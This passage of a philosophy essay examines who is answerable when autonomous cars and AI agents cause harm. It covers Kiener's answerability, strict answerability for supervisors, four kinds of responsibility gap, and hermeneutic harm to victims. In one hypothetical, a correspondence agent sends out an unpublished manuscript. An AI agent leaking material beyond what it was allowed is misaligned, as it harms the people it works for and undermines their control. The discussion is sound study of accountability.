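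On Kiener's account, a great many people are answerable for what a machine does. In one of his examples, Carol's software speeds a car up when its sensors detect clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day, the software and tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are both answerable, as are any testers, regulators or interface designers who contributed.

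Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This creates a problem, because victims can't demand an answer from everyone, and picking out a few people seems arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that a suitably placed person can solve this by volunteering to take responsibility. If the head of engineering does so for the crash, the family can fairly hold her answerable.

Kiener's account is less useful for latent gaps. In another example, Dan's settings make a car speed up dangerously. Carol's backup system would have malfunctioned with the same effect, but it is never activated. Kiener concludes that only Dan is answerable for the crash. Yet Carol's backup also had a dangerous flaw, and if she was careless about it, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would hold her directly to blame. Kiener intends his two facts to be sufficient for being answerable, not necessary, so he could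 add a duty to answer for risks. Without that duty, people whose agents have not yet harmed anyone would have nothing to answer for.

Baum and colleagues also propose strict answerability for agents that work with little supervision, based on the supervisor's earlier opportunity to take precautions. The research leader who writes the agenda for her correspondence agent is answerable if it sends out an unpublished manuscript, even if her agenda was sound.

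This makes it easier to know whom to ask, because her role identifies her in advance. It could also be hard on her, because the public may not distinguish between having to explain a disaster and having caused it through negligence. The arrangement is fairest when she has enough authority and information to take real precautions.

Kiener goes further and asks why anyone would still need blame if people reliably answered for harms. Blame remains appropriate when an inquiry finds fault, but he sees no reason to want it before then. This is plausible for the sea-air crash. But Ash skipped a test, so an honest answer would reveal the fault and give the family good reason to blame the firm.

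### Several problems under one name

The dispute about whether responsibility gaps exist may partly come from using one name for different problems. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that Matthias was writing specifically about moral culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this from three others:

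- A culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame although blame seems due.
- A moral accountability gap, where people can't explain their conduct or its effects to those concerned.
- A public accountability gap, where officials can't explain a decision to citizens.
- An active responsibility gap, where people lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in the first place.

The sea-air crash could involve some of these but not others. If nobody was at fault, nobody is culpable, and perhaps nobody should be. The maker can still be morally accountable by explaining to the family how the sensors failed, and the regulator can be publicly accountable by explaining why it approved them. If the car's software is so opaque that nobody can reconstruct the crash, both kinds of accountability may be missing even though everyone behaved well.

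The active responsibility gap, the last on the list, is closest to a failure in the duty of moral control because it concerns what people do before any harm occurs. A firm could have this gap even if it never had an accident.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* rejects both the view that the responsibility gap is a new and intractable problem and the view that it is a false problem. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue only about blame, although their position sounds like the second view. Even if their argument fully succeeds, it doesn't show that people can explain what their machines did.

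Veluwenkamp and Hindriks had recommended dropping the concept of a responsibility gap. In 2025, Veluwenkamp instead revised the concept by splitting it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

The two parts can occur separately. Suppose forty people worked on Ash's agent and no record shows who removed the test from the schedule. Someone is to blame but nobody can tell who, so there is an epistemic responsibility gap, which better records would have prevented. In the case of the sea-air cars, nobody is to blame, but the cars' control was still deficient. "Control misalignment" seems to describe that case well because it doesn't imply that anyone failed.

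From outside, however, the two cases may look the same. The family sees a death, a complicated machine and a company that names nobody. Only an investigation can show whether one of the forty people is to blame or nobody is, and a company with something to hide will prefer to say that nobody is.

### What victims can make of it

Most of these accounts concern what other people deserve or owe. Rebera, in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), asks instead how victims can make sense of what happened to them. Reactive attitudes are responses such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. P. F. Strawson described them in 1962 as part of treating someone as a participant in a relationship rather than an object to manage.

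People normally adjust these attitudes as they learn more. A woman whose neighbour drives into her fence may be furious, calm down when she hears he had a heart attack, and become angry again when she learns his doctor had told him not to drive. Rebera thinks this adjustment is an important part of how people come to understand a harm, and that artificial agents can disrupt it.

The cyclist's family could experience this in stages. They are angry with the driver, then learn that there wasn't one. They may then be angry with the car, which seemed to decide where to go, until someone tells them that it can't understand what it did. They turn to the engineers and learn that the engineers were careful. At each stage they have to give up their anger at one target without finding a more fitting one.

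Rebera calls the resulting injury hermeneutic harm, damage to a person's ability to make sense of what has happened to her. It is secondary because it comes in addition to the death. It can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real, so a sound proof that nobody deserves blame would not prevent it.

Strict answerability could help here, because it gives the family a person to question when they have nobody to blame. An engineer can meet them, explain the corrosion and tell them what the company has done about the other cars. By doing so, she at least acknowledges that their loss concerns her. Some families will want this, and others may find it unbearable to hear that everyone did their job well.

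Enablers can prepare for such a meeting before any accident by keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did and by deciding who will speak to the people it harms. These preparations would not have saved the cyclist, but if the company made none, it may leave the family without an explanation it could have given. It would be to blame for that even if it was not to blame for the crash.
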